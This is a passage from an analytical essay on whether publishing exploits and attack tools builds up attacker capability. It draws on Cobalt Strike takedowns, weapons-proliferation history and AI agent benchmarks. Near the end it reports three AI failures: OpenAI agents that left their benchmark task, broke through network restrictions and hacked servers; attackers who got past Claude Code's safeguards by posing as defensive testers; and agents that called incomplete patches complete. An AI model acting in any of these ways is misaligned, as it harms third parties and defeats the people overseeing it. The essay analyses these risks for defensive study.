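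The number of exploited flaws did not rise as it should have if every new public exploit brought its share of attacks. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and picking the flaws that promise the best return. A gang that can run ten campaigns at a time gains little when the number of available exploits rises from 100 to 160. A public scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the extra flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones, although its scores depend partly on how serious a flaw appears on paper.

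This counts against the simplest form of the proliferation argument, in which more published exploits mean more attacks within weeks. But the supply of working exploits may have grown by less than two thirds. One of Mosk's sources is an index of repositories on GitHub, a website where people share code. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that when a team at VulnCheck reviews such repositories, the most common reason for rejecting one is that it contains no exploit code. Fake exploits written by AI have also become common for high-profile flaws.

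The estimates are also imprecise. According to Mosk, they rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms but not a moderate change. Ranges calculated from the published standard errors show how large a change would still be consistent with the estimates.

| Number of flaws at the firms with access | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
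| Already exploited when published | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| First exploited in the three months after publication | −20% | −78% to +191% |
| Public exploit code within three months | +65% | −2% to +179% |

The total over three months rules out a doubling. The fourth row matters more for the argument about publication, because it excludes attacks that had begun by the day the flaw became public. The data in that row are consistent with even a near-tripling. Only five of the flaws that the firms published in the launch period were first exploited after disclosure and within 90 days. The counts of exploited flaws also cover only two months of publications after the launch, April and May 2026, when the flood was just beginning.

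Catalogues record when an attack became known, and some of the 13 firms run the teams that detect attacks on their own products. Those teams might have missed some attacks if they were busy with the new flaws. Mosk found much the same pattern using only CISA's catalogue, which depends less on any one company's reports.

The benefit defenders hoped for hasn't appeared yet either. If the firms were finding flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days in their products should eventually fall, but it had not changed by the time of the study. Attackers had probably prepared most of the mid-2026 zero-days before the launch, and with only about four a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect so soon.

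The firms in Glasswing were mainly announcing flaws in their own products, usually together with a fix, and many of those products update themselves. Glasswing therefore did not test the kind of publication that people argue about most, in which a researcher posts an exploit for an unpatched flaw. The evidence from Cyentia and from Mitra and Ransbotham is more relevant to whether a researcher should do that, although those studies have weaker designs.

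Mosk followed each flaw for three months at most, which is too short for some products. For half of the exploited flaws in the Chinese firms' products, the first evidence of exploitation appeared more than 175 days after publication.

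## How long published exploits, techniques and tools stay in use

Three months of data can't show whether published attack methods accumulate, because techniques, tools and even old exploits can stay in use for years.

### A stock that levels off

Suppose that *a* new methods become public each year and that a share *d* of the existing stock stops working each year. If S is the size of the stock, then

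yearly change in S = a − d × S

The stock stops changing when gains equal losses, at S = a/d. If methods fail at a steady rate, d is 0.693 divided by their half-life in years. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| New methods a year | Half-life | Stock settles near |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 years | 1,150 |
| 800 | 1 year | 1,150 |
| 800 | 2 years | 2,300 |
| 400 | 4 years | 2,300 |

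Researchers could publish attack methods twice as fast without increasing the number that still work in the long run, if methods also stopped working twice as fast. The effect of faster publication therefore depends on the speed of repair, and slower repair can do as much harm as faster publication.

The stock also responds slowly to a change in the rate of publication. If publication jumped from 400 to 800 a year and the half-life stayed at two years, the stock would rise from 1,150 to only about 1,730 in the first two years. If the surge in flaws in 2026 is having this kind of effect, most of the increase has yet to happen.

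A few long-lived methods can make up a large share of those that still work. Suppose that 380 of the 400 new methods each year are exploits with a half-life of two years and the other 20 are techniques with a half-life of 20 years. The number of working exploits levels off near 1,100, and the number of working techniques levels off near 580 after several decades. Techniques are then 5% of the methods published but about a third of those that still work.

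The number of published flaws is a poor guide to the value of *a*. *Security Stagflation*, an article from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, reports that an association of incident response teams raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 published flaws. Part of the increase comes from AI-assisted discovery, but part comes from VulnCheck giving catalogue numbers to a backlog of flaws that had none. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited only 1% of flaws in 2025. If the same share applied to the 66,000 flaws forecast for 2026, about 660 would become methods that attackers use.

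### Why attackers keep old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, argue that criminals who attack the general public have good reason not to use every flaw they could. In their model, turning a flaw into a reliable exploit costs a lot once, and using it afterwards costs very little. The exploit gradually loses targets as users install patches and antivirus products learn to recognise the attack:

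N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number of machines the exploit works against at first, and λ is how fast patches and detection together remove them. The attacker should build another exploit only when the extra machines it reaches are worth more than the work. A second exploit for a software version that the attacker can already break into reaches hardly any extra machines, so it should be rare.

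They tested this on records of attacks on more than a million computers with Symantec's security software, covering up to three years for each computer. They paired attacks on the same computers and checked whether the later attack used the same flaw as the earlier one. A different flaw was more likely than the same one only when the attacks were more than two years apart. About 20% of the pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. A constant half-life of two years would have left nearly 40%, so reuse seems to decline slowly at first and then faster.

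The prediction about second exploits mostly held too, although the results for server software were mixed. The clearest exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two flaws in the same version. Allodi and colleagues found that the public exploit code for one flaw was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, with different variable names. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to make, so even this case fits the model.

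If Allodi and colleagues are right, the number of published methods exaggerates what attackers gain from them. A hundred exploits for the same version of a program give a mass attacker little more than one good exploit does. The researchers infer that further disclosures for that version carry limited risk, and they cite research that found at most ten to twelve exploits in criminals' attack kits. Some risk remains, because a spare exploit could become useful if users fixed the flaw behind the first exploit but not the flaw behind the spare.

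There are several reasons to be cautious about this evidence of reuse. The Symantec data date from 2013 or earlier. Security software recognises familiar attacks more easily than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it was. The statistical model explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. If AI lets attackers make new exploits with almost no effort, they will have much less reason to keep using old ones.

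### The age of the flaws under attack

More recent figures show attackers using both very new flaws and very old ones. The *2025 Talos Year in Review*, from the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, ranks the flaws that attackers targeted most in 2025. A flaw called React2Shell came first only three weeks after its disclosure, and one disclosed 12 years earlier came seventh.

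According to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*, 32% of the most targeted flaws were at least ten years old. Log4Shell, a set of flaws in the logging component Log4j that attackers have exploited since 2021, was still in the top ten. Companies may run Log4j without knowing it, because it sits inside many other products, or may hesitate to update it for fear of breaking an old application.

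GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, similarly reported in its *2025 Mass Internet Exploitation Report* (2025) that 40% of the flaws attackers exploited in 2024 were at least four years old. Its *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026) found that flaws from before 2015 drew 7.3 million attack sessions in the second half of 2025, four times as many as flaws from 2023 and 2024.

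A single flaw from 1999 accounts for most of the 7.3 million sessions, which makes that comparison less striking. Without it, the old flaws would have drawn less than twice as many sessions as those from 2023 and 2024. Even with it, the old flaws made up only about 0.25% of the 2.97 billion malicious sessions that GreyNoise recorded. Sending an old exploit to every address on the internet also takes very little effort, so a large number of attempts doesn't mean many succeed.

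CISA's catalogue offers a more direct test of persistence, because every flaw in it has been exploited at some point. It contained more than 1,500 flaws in February 2026. Attackers had exploited 65% of them, or nearly 1,000, in the previous year, according to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, as cited in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Some flaws were only added to the catalogue during that year, so the share of older ones still being exploited is probably lower. The other 35% had no recorded attacks that year, which suggests that many exploits eventually fall out of use, although some attacks surely went unnoticed.

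### Machines that nobody updates

Old exploits remain useful because some machines never get the fix. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's report. Each case is one flaw from CISA's catalogue on one system. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of being fixed soon.

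The share of cases still open fell quickly at first, then levelled off. If organisations had kept fixing machines at the pace of the first 28 days, only 9% of cases would have been open by about day 64, and practically none after a year. An exploit's targets therefore seem to disappear quickly at first and then hardly at all, which keeps an old exploit worth using. If a flaw affects a million machines and 9% never get the fix, the exploit still has 90,000 targets years later.

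The number of cases in Qualys's data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The share still open at day 28 fell from 45% to 35%, but the number rose from 31 million to 184 million, so organisations were falling behind even though they were fixing more. Some of the growth may be due to Qualys scanning more machines, and Qualys has a reason to stress the problem because it sells software for managing repairs.

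Verizon's figures also worsened in 2025, when organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi gives a median of nine days. This is probably lower because Abbasi counts each case separately, while Verizon waits until an organisation has fixed a flaw on every machine, and the last machine takes much longer than the typical one.

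Publishing more flaws does not necessarily slow repairs in proportion. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in one monthly release, a record according to Zorz (2026), in *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)*. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so someone with an ordinary Windows computer can install hundreds of them at once, but a company with software from 200 makers cannot install all its fixes that way.

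Small and poorly funded organisations probably make up much of the tail. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. A business without such a policy may still be up to date, since many products update themselves, but automatic updates are unlikely to help with old or specialised software.

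Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect has been a fairly reasonable gamble, because there were far more vulnerable companies than criminals trained to attack them, and a small firm could expect to be left alone. If AI-driven attack tools remove that shortage of attackers, old exploits could do much more harm even if nobody publishes new ones. On this view, much of the danger comes from what is already public, whereas the proliferation argument is usually about what researchers release next.

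Some devices will never get a fix. Nearly 40% of the most targeted flaws on the Talos list affected end-of-life devices, which their makers no longer support. Cisco calls these devices unpatchable and argues that European cybersecurity policy overlooks the problem. Cisco has an interest in saying this because it sells replacements, but it is right that patching rules can't help. An exploit for such a device keeps working until somebody unplugs the device or shields it from the network.

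### EternalBlue after 2017

By one measure, attempts to use EternalBlue were more common two years after the fix than during the outbreaks of 2017. The security firm ESET was blocking hundreds of thousands of attempts a day in May 2019, and had seen a record number between February and March, according to SC Magazine's *Attempted cyberattacks using EternalBlue exploit soar in recent months*.

Not all of these attempts were criminal. Verdict reports that ESET attributed part of the rise to companies' security teams using the exploit to look for vulnerable machines on their own networks. Many of the others may have been left over from 2017. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* found that WannaCry still had the most detections in 2019 of any malware using the exploit, and almost four times as many as all other ransomware combined. WannaCry spreads by itself, so an infected machine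 can keep attacking others for years with no criminal involved. The kill switch may have helped it persist, because owners whose files remained intact had little reason to notice the infection.

The number of targets was falling throughout this period. In 2020, Rapid7 found that more than 100 sources a day were still attacking with EternalBlue, but that the number of vulnerable servers on the internet had fallen steeply since WannaCry, according to Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem*. Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 5,565 systems that still appeared vulnerable, some of which were certainly decoys. Three years earlier, according to Verdict, Shodan had listed 21,090 unpatched machines at Amazon alone, and six other organisations had more.

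Kopriva's count covers only systems that anyone on the internet can reach. It leaves out machines inside company networks, which an intruder can attack after getting in some other way. There may be many more of these, and nobody outside the companies can count them.

Some computers are more likely than others to stay vulnerable. In 2018, the antivirus company Avira found that attackers were repeatedly infecting the same computers through EternalBlue, according to Security Affairs' *Cracked Windows installations are serially infected with EternalBlue exploit code*. Many were running unlicensed copies of Windows, whose users may have been unable or unwilling to install official updates. Unless the flaw is fixed, such a computer can be reinfected after the malware is removed.

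EternalBlue therefore still belongs to the accumulated stock, since anyone can get it and it still works on some machines. But it is far less useful to an attacker than it was in May 2017, when it could reach hundreds of thousands of machines. A simple count of working methods gives a nearly exhausted exploit the same weight as a new one.

### Techniques and tools

Techniques change much less. Talos found phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages, in 40% of the incidents it responded to in 2025. The subject lines still concerned invoices, payments and meetings, and about 60% of their most common words were the same as in 2024. Ransomware groups commonly logged in with real employees' accounts and used ordinary administration tools, such as PowerShell, the scripting program that comes with Windows. A software maker can't prevent this with a patch without hindering the victim's own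 administrators.

Mimikatz, a tool built around a technique of this kind, extracts passwords and other login credentials from a Windows computer that the attacker has already broken into. The attacker can often use these to get into other computers. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, released it in 2011 to demonstrate a weakness in how Windows handled passwords. Criminals and states adopted it. Russia's NotPetya malware contained a modified version, which helped it spread to computers that already had the fix for EternalBlue.

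Fifteen years after its release, Mimikatz still appears in a significant portion of incident responders' cases at Cisco Talos, according to the company's *From the field to the report and back again*. Microsoft has strengthened Windows against it several times, which is a benefit of Delpy's decision to publish. But Windows has to keep some proof of users' identity so that they don't have to type their password for every action, and an intruder with full control of the machine can try to steal that proof. No single update can end this theft, though defenders can make it harder to carry out and easier to detect.

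### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is also used after a break-in, but it is a commercial product. Security testers use it to imitate an intruder and control the machines they have entered. TechTarget dates the tool to 2012 and reports that attackers have used it for ransomware ever since. Fortra, a cybersecurity company, acquired it in 2020. Criminals mostly use "cracked" copies, usually older versions, that run without a licence. State-sponsored groups have used it too, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*.

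By 2021, any attacker could obtain some version of Cobalt Strike, according to the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2021). The security company Proofpoint had counted 161% more real attacks involving the tool than a year earlier, according to a Threatpost story reposted by a forum moderator called silversurfer. More of its users were now ordinary criminals than advanced groups. The proliferation argument predicts this spread from skilled to less skilled attackers, which happened here with a product that its maker had never intended to give away.

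That year, criminals used a cracked copy to attack Ireland's public health service. According to Microsoft, they took over more than 80% of its IT system and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Over two years, attackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organisations, began legal and technical action against the cracked copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes this as a change of approach for the company, which had previously concentrated on the servers that controlled a particular family of malware. The partners seized more than 200 domains, mostly through the US courts, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

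In June 2024, police in seven countries took action against unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike in Operation Morpheus. The UK's National Crime Agency led the operation, and Europol coordinated the international work. They gave hosting companies in 27 countries a list of 690 internet addresses associated with unlicensed copies, and 593 of those addresses (86%) were offline by the end of the week, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike*.

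Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reports that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in circulation fell by 80% over two years. Fortra also said that illicit servers were by then lasting less than a week after detection in the United States, and less than two weeks worldwide. If the 80% figure is even roughly right, the spread of an attack tool can be partly reversed.

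It is Fortra's own figure, however, and Fortra has an obvious interest in showing that its product is under control. It also can't refer to every copy on criminals' hard drives, because nobody can count those. The partners can count the servers they detect, and that number depends on how long each server lasts:

servers running on a given day ≈ new servers per day × days each one lasts

If criminals set up ten illicit servers a day and each lasts 35 days, 350 are running at any time. If takedowns cut the lifetime to seven days, only 70 are running, a fall of 80%, even though criminals are setting up as many as before. That would still be worthwhile, because an intruder who loses a server after a week has less time to do damage and has to pay for another, but it would not mean that 80% of the criminals had given up the tool.

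The figure could also fall because criminals learned to hide. Recorded Future noted in 2021 that many attackers left Cobalt Strike on its default settings, which made their servers easy to recognise, while advanced groups customised it to avoid detection. Takedowns remove the careless users first. Others may have switched to a different tool, which would make Cobalt Strike less common without reducing the number of attacks.

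The campaign also had advantages that would be hard to repeat. Fortra owned the software and could go to court over illegal copies, and the copies relied on servers that hosting companies could switch off. Mimikatz is free and open-source and runs on the victim's own computer, so neither approach would work against it. Legal action over illegal copies would also not work against the many AI hacking agents whose developers have released the code for anyone to use.

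## Can people without expertise use a published method?

Published methods add to accumulated capability only if people other than their inventors can use them. People with written instructions for nuclear and biological weapons have usually still faced years of difficult work. Software is different because a working exploit contains much of the skill that went into it, and AI agents can now supply some of the rest. In the best-documented case so far, an attacker with modest skills used AI to get into hundreds of poorly protected devices but mostly failed against better protected systems.

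### Building a bomb from the literature

In the classic account of tacit knowledge in weapons work, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the skills would die with them. A later generation would still have the physics textbooks but would have to repeat much of the original process of invention, so the bomb would, in an important though qualified sense, have been uninvented.

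The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence from the American and Soviet bomb projects. Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project at first expected the design to be easy once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

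This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviets also had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had wrecked. Dennis gives a cleaner example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. In 1952 the United States founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, whose designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one did not bring down the tower holding the device. However, they were trying new kinds of design, which probably explains some of the failure.

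The Nth Country Experiment, a secret project that Livermore began in 1964, is evidence to the contrary. The laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of the project, they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give anything away. After about three years they had a design for a plutonium bomb. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

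The physicists recognised two advantages over their predecessors at Los Alamos. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. The experiment therefore supports two parts of the proliferation argument: that a demonstration removes doubt about whether something is possible, and that people can combine separate publications to work out something none of them contains.

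But these readers were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They could use the laboratory's computers and never had to build anything. According to appendices to their report, a typical plutonium plant would cost $60 million and need several hundred people to run it. Frank thought that passing on understanding was much harder than passing on blueprints.

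The two accounts are compatible. The experiment shows that excellent physicists could work out a fairly crude design from public literature, but not that they could have built it. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis concludes that lacking tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. For nuclear weapons, a delay of several years is valuable because it gives other governments time to react.

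### Why bioweapons programmes struggled

In 2002 virologists in New York state made a polio virus from commercially available materials and published the experiment, which raised fears that terrorists could do the same. Vogel explains in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* that the hard part was preparing one ingredient. The researchers had to learn to judge by sight and other senses when it was ready. People who lacked this know-how failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials.

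Vogel argued against the idea that biotechnology is becoming "deskilled", so that people with minimal training can do what once took experts. Another example is the synthetic bacterial genome that a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute published in 2008. The work took ten researchers several years, with help from three specialist companies, even though the institute already had experience in the field.

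Whole weapons programmes had similar trouble. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews its findings. After almost three decades, the Americans could research, produce and test biological agents but had no weapon that suited their military. Aum lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists.

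So missing tacit knowledge was only part of the problem, and bad management seems to have done a lot of the damage. Secrecy made both worse. An earlier article by Ouagrham-Gormley, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, points out that secrecy restricts how knowledge spreads, even though secret programmes depend heavily on people learning from one another.

One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, praised the book but complained that it never defines success. He writes that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town, yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. Hymans infers that causing mass death may be easier than making a weapon an army can use, since an army needs precise targeting and has to protect its own troops. He also notes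 that the South African programme, which the book treats as a failure, supplied the assassination weapons it was mainly meant to produce.

This objection matters for computing too. How much skill an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants. Breaking into one particular bank without being noticed takes more skill than breaking into any vulnerable company.

Telling people that a weapon is easy to make can also do harm, even if the weapon is hard to make. Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying they were easy to produce. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and it arose without anyone having to publish a usable method.

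In January 2024, Ouagrham-Gormley did not think that AI would remove the barrier. In her view, new tools require new forms of expertise to solve the problems they create (George Mason University, 2024). AI companies have since become less confident that the barrier will hold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, but the companies could no longer assume that they wouldn't.

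### The skill inside an exploit

Equipment can replace skills that a method once required. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA that biologists now use routinely. At first it worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and today's users need only learn to operate it.

Software makes this transfer much easier. Someone who writes a reliable exploit has found out by trial and error what makes it fail, and has put the solutions into the code. The next user's computer follows the same instructions exactly, so the user doesn't have to interpret them, as a virologist interprets a protocol, or deal with living material that behaves differently each time. That is why people could use the phf script in 1996 without understanding it.

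An exploit written for one version of a program may fail against another, and then the user needs some skill to find out why. An intruder also has to choose worthwhile targets, work out what is on the first machine, move from there to more valuable ones, avoid setting off alarms, and turn the access into money or intelligence. An exploit file does none of this, and although tools such as Cobalt Strike help with some of it, a person still has to decide what to do with them.

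Murphy and Stone say a shortage of people who can do all this has protected many companies. They rely partly on research on the Conti ransomware group, which advertised jobs that required a good deal of knowledge and training. Well-paid software jobs also compete for the same people, and the risk of arrest puts some off. The evidence from Conti is indirect, since a gang may advertise jobs simply to replace people who leave.

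A simple calculation shows how much each kind of help might be worth. If an intrusion has several stages and the attacker has to get through all of them, then

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of getting through one stage. Suppose that there are four stages and a beginner has a 30% chance at each. The beginner then succeeds in 0.8% of attempts. A perfect exploit for the first stage raises this to 2.7%, so the beginner still nearly always fails. If an AI agent also doubles the chance at each of the other three stages, success rises to about 22%.

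The numbers are invented, and the stages of a real attack are not independent, because an organisation that is careful about one thing tends to be careful about others. But the calculation shows why an exploit by itself may do little for a beginner who wants a particular victim. A beginner who doesn't mind who the victims are can make up for lack of skill by attacking many organisations. At a 2.7% success rate, an attacker who tries 10,000 organisations gets into about 270.

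### Agents against 209 known flaws

In 2024, Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could exploit few flaws without a description of them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 209 publicly disclosed flaws in how programs handle memory. For each flaw, the AI systems had to write an input that triggered it and, in a separate task, repair it. In both tasks, they received diagnostics from a crash the flaw had caused.

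| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 attacked more successfully than they repaired. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more successfully than it attacked, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex are the fairest pair to compare because they ran in the same surrounding software. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. If later models repeated this pattern, attackers would gain more from each new generation than defenders would, though two models are not enough to establish a trend.

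An attack succeeded if it reproduced the crash or other visible signs of the flaw, which is closer to an early proof of concept than to a working break-in tool. The agent also already had the diagnostics, and its training data may have included public advisories or fixes for the same flaws. GPT-5.5's 96% success rate therefore does not mean that a beginner could use the model to break into 96% of machines with known flaws.

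In other parts of the study, Heldt and colleagues tried further exploits after the defender had stopped the first one. At least one worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. An interval is a series of tests during which nobody changed the software. Some intervals came in the middle of a repair and many came from the same session, so this does not mean that 18% of finished patches fail.

In a related experiment, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch before trying again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. Some of these wins may not reflect successful attacks, because the attacker also won if the patch did not build or broke the program's normal functions. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In one of them, the patch stopped the original exploit, the agent read the patch, and a later test showed a successful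 attack. So an agent can do at least some of the adapting that an exploit file can't.

The study also included five software environments whose flaws were not public. The researchers had reported some of these flaws privately, and those remained unpatched. The difference between the scores on these tasks and the scores on the 209 public flaws does not show how much publication helps attackers, because the tasks differed in difficulty, in the AI systems tested and in scoring. The public flaws were scored pass or fail, while the nonpublic tasks allowed partial credit, with different criteria for attacks and repairs.

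In seven pairs of attacks by GPT-6 Sol, matched by task, telling the agent where to look improved one result, worsened two and left four unchanged. Seven pairs are far too few to show whether such hints help an attacker.

Heldt and colleagues measured what agents do alone, not how much they improve a person's performance. To find out whether agents replace expertise, researchers would have to give the same authorised test to beginners and experts, with and without an agent. If the agent brought the beginners' results close to the experts', it would be supplying the missing skill, but if both groups improved equally, it would mostly be saving labour.

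A beginner also has more trouble noticing when an agent is wrong. Of 12 nonpublic repairs with known scores that agents described as complete, nine got less than full marks. This could hurt inexperienced defenders more than inexperienced attackers. An attacker often finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, but a defender may not learn that a patch was incomplete until someone bypasses it.

Agents can do much more than reproduce crashes. Heldt and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside their assigned task to look for solutions to a benchmark. They used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions and broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents evidently found targets and adapted to real networks without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI, a leading developer, was running them with reduced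 safeguards, so the incident does not show what a beginner could do with a public model.

### The FortiGate campaign

The most detailed public evidence about a less skilled attacker comes from early 2026. Amazon's security staff found a server on which a Russian-speaking attacker had left attack plans, stolen data and the source code of tools, unencrypted and open to anyone. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that this person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network.

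The attacker got in through firewalls whose owners had left the management pages reachable from the internet, protected only by weak or reused passwords with no second login check. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the campaign and write tools. In several organisations, the attacker took over the central Windows system that manages user accounts and copied its full database of login credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which is often a step towards ransomware.

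AWS rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. It reports that the AI produced technically accurate commands, but that the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. The attacker could not adapt exploit code or work out why an attempt had failed. Notes on the server recorded patched services, closed connections and exploits that did not apply to the target's version of the software. One assessment described a victim's key systems as "well-protected". When an organisation resisted, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one.

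This is what the calculation about stages would predict. AI gave the attacker enough help to go through a very large number of easy targets, but not enough to get through the harder stages reliably. The attacker also left the whole operation on an open server, which suggests that the AI had not supplied much skill at staying hidden. This case may not be typical, because an attacker who used AI and hid it well would be much less likely to end up in a report.

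AWS estimates that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. AWS sells security services, and nobody can check its estimate by observing the same attacker without AI. Criminals were scanning the internet for weak passwords long before language models existed. The variety of custom tools is better evidence that AI helped, because a small group with limited programming ability would have found them hard to write without it.

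The attacker relied on well-known open-source tools, including a component based on Mimikatz. The AI-written plans also cited academic research on offensive AI agents. AWS takes this to suggest that the attacker follows the literature, but the citations may equally have come from the model, so the attacker may not have read the research. Stricter rules on disclosing software flaws would not have prevented the first break-ins, which depended on passwords.

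### CyberStrikeAI

The campaign has also provided one of the clearest links between a public agent framework and real attacks. CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform that connects AI models to more than 100 security tools, first appeared on 8 November 2025, according to Rankiteo's *Fortinet*, a secondary account. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet traffic analysis company Team Cymru, found the platform running at an internet address that Amazon had named. Traffic records showed the same address communicating with FortiGate devices.

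If the release date is right, the attacker picked up the framework within about three months. The Hacker News (2026) states that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks. That is likely, but the evidence shows only that the tool and the traffic were at the same address. It does not show which break-ins, if any, the tool performed. AWS's account names several other open-source tools but not CyberStrikeAI.

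Team Cymru saw 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February, most of them in China, Singapore and Hong Kong, according to SC Media. Only one had a reported connection to the hacked firewalls. Some of the others may have belonged to security testers or curious people. The count is also a poor measure of total use, since a copy inside a private network might not be visible from outside.

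The developer is based in China, and Team Cymru's researcher Will Thomas assessed that the developer has "some ties to the Chinese government". SC Media went further and associated the tool itself with Chinese state-sponsored operations. But the only documented attacker spoke Russian and seemed to want money. A developer's origin is a poor guide to who will use an open-source tool, because anyone can download it. The same is true of the framework that Happe and colleagues connect with the attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance in July 2026.

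### Forum posts, downloads and a state-linked campaign

The evidence for two earlier frameworks is weaker. HexStrike-AI, which a security researcher released in 2025, also connects language models to a large collection of testing tools. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix's network equipment. Some claimed to have succeeded. These posts show that criminals noticed the framework within days, but they don't confirm that any attack worked, because sellers on these forums have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

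Villager, a security-testing tool, appeared in July 2025 on a public index of packages for the Python programming language. The security company Straiker traced it to a Chinese group called Cyberspike and reported about two months later that it had been downloaded more than 10,000 times. Straiker warned that Villager could become popular with criminals, as the testing tool Cobalt Strike had. The download figure doesn't measure how many attackers have the tool, because it includes downloads by researchers, security companies and automated systems that copy the whole index.

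In November 2025, Anthropic described a confirmed campaign in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, rather than a public agent framework. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers got around the model's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions.

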